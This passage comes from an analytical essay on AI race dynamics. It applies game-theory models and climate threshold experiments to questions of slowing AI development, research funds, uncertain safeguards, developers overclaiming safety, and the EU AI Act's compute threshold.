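Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The timing of Amodei's first essay added to the suspicion, and some readers took it for marketing, because Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible stock market listing (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

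In these models, the critics could be right about who profits but wrong about the danger. Two racing developers create much less risk than four or five in Gan's scenario, so a rule that kept newcomers out could make both people safer and incumbents richer. When both of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria exist, firms also earn more by pacing than by racing, so we should expect self-interested companies to ask for help with slowing down. But neither model includes higher prices or the political power of a few large companies. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, as a cartel would, and Gan recommends treating agreements about research speed separately from agreements about prices or output. A rule that slows the leaders while letting followers catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, would address more of the critics' objection than one that keeps every company in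 its current position.

### Would slowing down let rivals ahead?

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Tan's preemption model has the same logic: each player expects that if it waits, the other will deploy. Amodei accepts part of the objection and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and improving protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

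How long a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends partly on the size of that lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader on the threshold that slows to g, the speed at which the threshold rises, stays ahead for a time even if its rival races. Suppose the rival needs six months at full speed to reach the leader's present capability, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The leader can then pace for 12 months before the rival catches up. Chip restrictions could lengthen that period by slowing the rival down. This seems to be the best argument for combining chip restrictions with pacing, as Amodei does.

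If the rival is still racing when the lead runs out, the leader has given up its advantage for a temporary reduction in risk, so it needs an agreement before then. But the measures that preserve the lead may make an agreement harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side notice trouble early but doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

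## Which results of fixed-threshold games survive a movable threshold

Any companies or governments that agreed to slow AI down would be able to move the danger threshold, but the best-developed theory of such agreements assumes that players can't move it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, ten players contribute chips to reach a threshold, and complete safety is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips. To see how much of this applies to AI, we can let the players move the threshold and then change the game's other assumptions one at a time.

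### A research fund in the threshold game

Suppose the game also has a research fund, and each euro paid into it lowers the threshold by two chips for everyone. This threshold is an amount of effort, so a lower one is better, unlike with AI's danger threshold.

If Q is the number of chips, r the euros in the fund and T the original threshold, the group is safe when Q ≥ T − 2r. That is the same as

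Q + 2r ≥ T,

so a euro of research does exactly what two more chips would do. Research is just a cheaper way to abate, at €0.50 per chip, except that it doesn't slow gradual climate change and so doesn't earn the usual €0.05 per chip. The dividing line moves from 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips to 15/0.5 = 30. The range in the 140/160 treatment is 20 chips wide, so complete safety becomes an equilibrium in a game where all ten groups failed.

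To check this, suppose the other nine players do their share and one player considers holding back the last six chips, or the research that replaces them:

| | Six expensive chips | €3 of research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €6.00 | €3.00 |
| Player's own return from slower climate change | €0.30 | None |
| Saving from holding back | €5.70 | €3.00 |
| Expected loss from 30 points more risk | €4.50 | €4.50 |
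| Better choice | Hold back | Pay |

Research makes safety cheaper for the buyer but not for the group. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.50 to the ten players together, so its net cost to the group is €0.50, the same as research. If everyone does their share, each player ends with €12.00 either way. But the buyer of a chip has a net cost of €0.95 while the other nine players together gain €0.45, whereas the buyer of research has a net cost of only €0.50. Cooperation depends on the buyer's own cost, so subsidizing the expensive chips could have the same effect.

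The bad equilibrium also survives. If nobody else contributes, a single player can buy ten cheap chips and €10 of research, which together are worth 30 chips, far short of 140. This would change only if research became productive enough for one player to reach the threshold alone. At 15 chips per euro, a player could reach 160 for a net €10.50, which is better than losing €15. A laboratory that found a cheap solution to alignment and shared it would be in a similar position. Otherwise, a movable threshold changes the numbers in Barrett and Dannenberg's model but not its logic.

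### Research with uncertain results

The fund buys exactly two chips per euro, but real research is less predictable. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, made much more progress on some alignment failures than on others.

Suppose a euro of research lowers the threshold by between 1.5 and 2.5 chips, with every value equally likely, and nobody learns the value until the game is over. Then €30 of research lowers the threshold by between 45 and 75 chips. This adds 30 chips to the range of uncertainty, which was originally 20 chips wide. The €30 that used to guarantee safety now leaves a 19% chance of catastrophe.

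The group could still guarantee safety by paying €40, which is enough even if each euro buys only 1.5 chips, but this is no longer an equilibrium. The last euro helps only if research has worked about as badly as it can and the threshold is near the top of its range, so it is worth about two cents to the player who pays it. Players who care about expected money stop at about €27 in total, which leaves a 35% chance of catastrophe. Cooperation is therefore only partial, whereas on the wrong side of the original dividing line it collapses.

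This kind of uncertainty grows with spending, so a group that relies more on research knows less about where the threshold will end up. A reliable method can therefore be better even if it is less productive. If each euro bought exactly 1.6 chips, the dividing line would be 24 and complete safety would again be an equilibrium. Each player would pay €3.75 instead of €2.71, but would be about €4.20 better off on average because the risk would be gone.

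### Safety that makes capability more profitable

In the climate game, a lower threshold benefits players only by improving their chance of avoiding the loss. In AI, better safeguards can also make a more capable system worth building, which is how risk compensation arises.

Suppose players can also expand their business. Each unit of expansion earns its owner g euros but raises the threshold by one chip for everyone. In the 140/160 game, each unit adds 5 percentage points of risk, which costs the player who expands an expected €0.75. If g is €0.40, nobody expands and the research fund works as before. If the same research also makes capability easier to sell and raises g to €0.90, everyone wants to expand and the safe equilibrium disappears. The dividing line is now the smaller of 15/0.5 and 15/g, so it falls from 30 chips to 16.7.

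Experiments on solar geoengineering offer some evidence of how people respond to this kind of protection. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and critics fear that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, tested this with 120 students who played in groups of three. Each player had 100 units of money per period and could invest some of it in mitigation, which reduced everyone's losses. From the sixth period on, players in half of the sessions could also use free but imperfect geoengineering after seeing how much their group had mitigated. Players with this option invested an average of 41.0 units in mitigation, compared with 32.6 for those without it.

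That is the opposite of risk compensation, but the likely reason doesn't apply to AI safeguards. The group got the highest level of geoengineering that any member chose, and too much of it was costly. Players who feared that someone would choose too much could mitigate more to reduce the need for it. Better alignment doesn't threaten rivals in this way. The game also kept the reward for not mitigating fixed, so it tested whether people mitigate less when they have a backup, not what they do when safety makes the dangerous activity more profitable.

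Fear of risk compensation can do harm even when no one compensates. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), a policymaker in each group decided whether to use geoengineering, while the other players decided how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so held back a technology that would have made everyone better off. People who propose delaying safety research because developers might misuse the gains could be making the same mistake, although their argument rests on commercial incentives that the game didn't include.

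### One threshold for each developer

Barrett and Dannenberg's players share one threshold and their chips count toward a common total, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms also share a threshold. But real developers each have their own systems and safeguards, and one careless developer could cause a catastrophe that harms all of them.

Suppose each of the ten players has a separate threshold with a range of 20 chips, and everyone loses €15 if anyone falls short. If the other nine are certain to be safe, research worth one chip lowers a player's own risk by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth €0.75 and the research costs €0.50, so the player buys it. But if each of the others has only a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all nine are safe is 63%, assuming their risks are independent. The same research is then worth only €0.47, so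 the player does better not to buy it.

Complete safety is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because each player must believe that every other player is at least 95.6% likely to be safe. With three players, 82% is enough. The number of players strongly affects this requirement, although it had no effect on the original dividing line.

Because the weakest safeguards put everyone at risk, a developer may also gain more from improving a rival's safeguards than from improving its own.

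### Who decides whether the threshold has moved?

In the laboratory, a spinning wheel set the threshold and a computer counted the chips. But AI developers mostly assess their own safeguards, so they can claim to have moved the threshold when they haven't.

Lying is less of a problem when the range is narrow enough. In the 140/160 game with the reliable research fund, a player who falsely claims to have paid €3 for research saves €3 but loses an expected €4.50, whether or not anyone discovers the lie.

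Sincere overconfidence is more dangerous. If the players believe that a euro buys 2.5 chips when it buys only two, they pay €24, think they are completely safe, and face a 60% chance of catastrophe. If they believe it buys three chips, they pay €20 and catastrophe is certain. A developer that overrates its safeguards has the same problem, and a penalty for lying won't help because the developer believes its own claim.

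When the range is too wide for cooperation, players benefit from making misleading claims. Barrett and Dannenberg asked players after the original experiment why they had made their proposals and pledges. When the range was narrow enough for cooperation, players said they mainly used pledges to signal what they meant to give. When it was too wide, they mainly used proposals and pledges to get others to give more. In the 100/200 treatment, the most common pledge was the maximum of 20 chips, made by 32% of players, but only two of the 100 players gave that many.

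Developers could use claims about safeguards in the same way, and these claims are harder to check than chip counts. They are therefore least reliable when the range is wide, which is also when an agreement most depends on them, because the danger alone doesn't deter cheating. Outside evaluators can help with both problems if they test how well the safeguards work, rather than only confirming that the developer has paid for them.

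### A target that shifts during play

In the original game, the range of thresholds stays the same throughout. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied what happens when the range shifts halfway through. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six treatments. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and could contribute up to four in each of ten rounds. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left.

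In two treatments, the players first learned that the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 150 tokens. After five rounds, they received a surprise warning that it would be close to 150. For the other groups, the conditions did not change during the game. Hurlstone and colleagues compared how many groups gave at least 100 tokens, the middle of the lower range, and how many gave at least 150, the middle of the higher range.

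| Threshold (tokens) | Gave at least 100 | Gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, known | 100% | Not compared |
| 50–150 | 80% | Not compared |
| 150, known | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Groups that received a warning gave significantly more in the second half than groups that had faced the 100–200 range from the start. But they were not significantly more likely to reach 150, even when the warning was very precise. They had spent five rounds aiming at a lower target, and five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in five rounds. A group that had given fewer than 50 by halfway could therefore no longer reach 150.

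Interim targets might reduce this problem. Hurlstone and colleagues' earlier paper describes an experiment by Milinski's group in which adding a target halfway through modestly increased the chance of reaching the final one. Renewed pledges may also help. In both the 2025 experiment and the later one, players could pledge again at the midpoint. In the experiment with the shifting threshold, these second pledges predicted how much groups gave, while the first ones did not.

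More than a third of groups failed when the known threshold was 150, which also weakens the conclusion that a known threshold needs no enforcer. A player who contributes an equal share keeps 10 tokens if the group succeeds, compared with 4 for someone who gives nothing and lets it fail. When the known threshold was 100, success left each player with 20 tokens, and every group succeeded. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but the group gains less from it when the threshold is higher. This is a reason to move the threshold, since research that makes it easier to meet could help even when there is no uncertainty to reduce.

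However, the experimenters moved the threshold in this experiment, to represent a natural change. The players couldn't cause the shift, prevent it or plan for it. The closest parallel in AI is a new jailbreak that suddenly makes existing systems more dangerous. The results don't show whether developers would pay to raise the danger threshold, or would do less while waiting for someone else to raise it.

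Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, give players more control. In one of their games, the cost of preventing a disaster depends on the players' own simulated emissions, staying low if they restrain themselves and rising steeply if they don't. In another, the backfire game, a policymaker can gamble on geoengineering. If it succeeds, it meets the group's threshold outright. If it fails, four citizens lose money and still face the original problem.

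Both games capture part of the AI problem, but neither lets players lower the threshold in small steps, as the research fund does. Adding the fund to the 140/160 treatment would be an easy way to test it. The theory predicts that groups could then coordinate on complete safety if a euro always buys two chips, but would stop short of it if a euro might buy anything from 1.5 to 2.5.

### Models in which risk responds to the players

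Theorists have gone further than experimenters in letting players affect their own risk. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, simulated players on a grid who each belong to several overlapping groups of five. Players either contribute or don't, and tend to copy neighbours who do better. If a group with S contributors misses its target T, its members lose their money with probability

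tanh[h(T − S)],

where tanh is a function that turns the shortfall into a number between 0 and 1, and h sets how sharply the risk rises. With a target of 4.5 and four contributors, the risk is 38% if h is 0.8 and almost 100% if h is 10.

When the target was moderate, a sharper rise in risk (a higher h) generally produced more cooperation, which fits the theory that a clear threshold deters free riding. But when the target was 4.5, so that all five members had to contribute, cooperation took over at h = 0.8 and died out at h = 10. At the higher value, a group that just missed the target fared no better than one that contributed nothing. This suggests that a demanding safety standard may work better if partial progress also reduces the risk. It doesn't refute Barrett's argument that gradual damage encourages free riding, because players here imitate one another rather than calculate their best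 response.

In this model, the risk depends on the size of the shortfall, but the cost of cooperation stays the same. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, let the level of cooperation, the risk and the cost all change together. Groups of N players need at least M cooperators. If they have fewer, every member loses an endowment b with probability r. The share of cooperators in the population, x, changes at the rate

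dx/dt = x(1 − x)(Prb − c),

where c is the cost of cooperating and P is the probability that exactly M − 1 of the other group members cooperate, so that one more would make the difference. Cooperation therefore spreads when a player's chance of preventing the loss is worth more than it costs. The risk changes at the rate

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[μ1(1 − x) − μ2x],

so defectors raise it and cooperators lower it, at speeds set by μ1 and μ2. The cost also falls as cooperation spreads or risk declines.

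In one of the paper's examples, groups have eight members and need five cooperators to reach the target. The population settles into one of two stable states, depending on where it starts. In the first, nobody cooperates, the risk is 100% and the cost is at its maximum of 0.3. In the second, 70% cooperate, the risk is about 22% and the cost is at its minimum of 0.1. By the paper's formula, about 81% of groups then reach the target. The state with no cooperation is stable whatever the parameters, so the bad equilibrium of the fixed-threshold game survives even when risk and cost both change with the players' behavior.

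The 22% risk in the better state comes from a kind of risk compensation. As cooperation lowers the risk, players have less reason to contribute, so cooperation stops spreading before the risk reaches zero. The falling cost is similar to the research fund, because cooperation lowers the cost of further safety. Wang and colleagues therefore deal with two of the complications in AI but leave out the others, since the required number of cooperators, M, never changes, everyone faces the same risk, and nobody can misreport it.

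Environmental economists have studied a related problem in managing fisheries, lakes and the climate. They call a sudden, lasting change in such a system a regime shift, and in some of their models its probability depends on how people use the resource. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener found that the best policy becomes more cautious when resource use affects the probability of a shift that changes how the system behaves afterwards. Tsur and Zemel considered a threshold at an unknown but fixed location, so any level a planner has already reached without a disaster must be safe, and only going further is risky.

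This reasoning fails for AI because the danger threshold, unlike Tsur and Zemel's, can fall. A developer therefore can't conclude that a system is safe because it has run for a year without a disaster. These regime-shift models also have a single planner, so they show how risk should affect a decision but leave out free riding and false claims.

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed number to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic (large-scale) risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the cut-off in California's SB 53. Exceeding this number triggers extra duties for the developer but doesn't ban the model. The European Commission can amend the number.

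Training compute is a rough guide to capability and doesn't measure safeguards, so the compute threshold can become wrong in two ways. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after two years a model as capable as one that used to need 10^25 operations needs only 2.5 × 10^24, and the presumption no longer covers it. If safeguards also improve until models at the original capability level are no longer dangerous, the presumption covers models that don't need the extra scrutiny. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so a threshold that nobody could amend would probably become a poor guide to danger.

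One important advantage of a fixed number is that everybody knows exactly what it is. Nobody can say precisely how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe, but a company can estimate its training compute before training starts. A regulator can attach duties and penalties to a known number, which creates a clear incentive that an uncertain danger threshold doesn't. Frequent or unpredictable amendments would weaken this advantage, because companies that thought the number might change before they finished training would again face a range of possible thresholds.

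The Commission's power to amend the number also gives developers a reason to argue that safety has improved enough to justify a higher one. Developers know the most about their own safeguards, but they gain from lighter duties. The Commission could reduce both problems by announcing in advance what evidence would justify a change and when it will review the number, and by relying on independent tests of safeguards.

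Policy could also treat increases and decreases in the cutoff for extra scrutiny differently. If new evidence shows that smaller models are dangerous, waiting to lower the cutoff leaves them without that scrutiny, and the groups that learned of a more demanding threshold halfway through the game show how hard it is to catch up. If safeguards have improved, waiting to raise the cutoff means that some developers do more testing and paperwork than they need to. This is a burden, especially for smaller companies, but it is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to lower the cutoff quickly and raise it only after independent testing.
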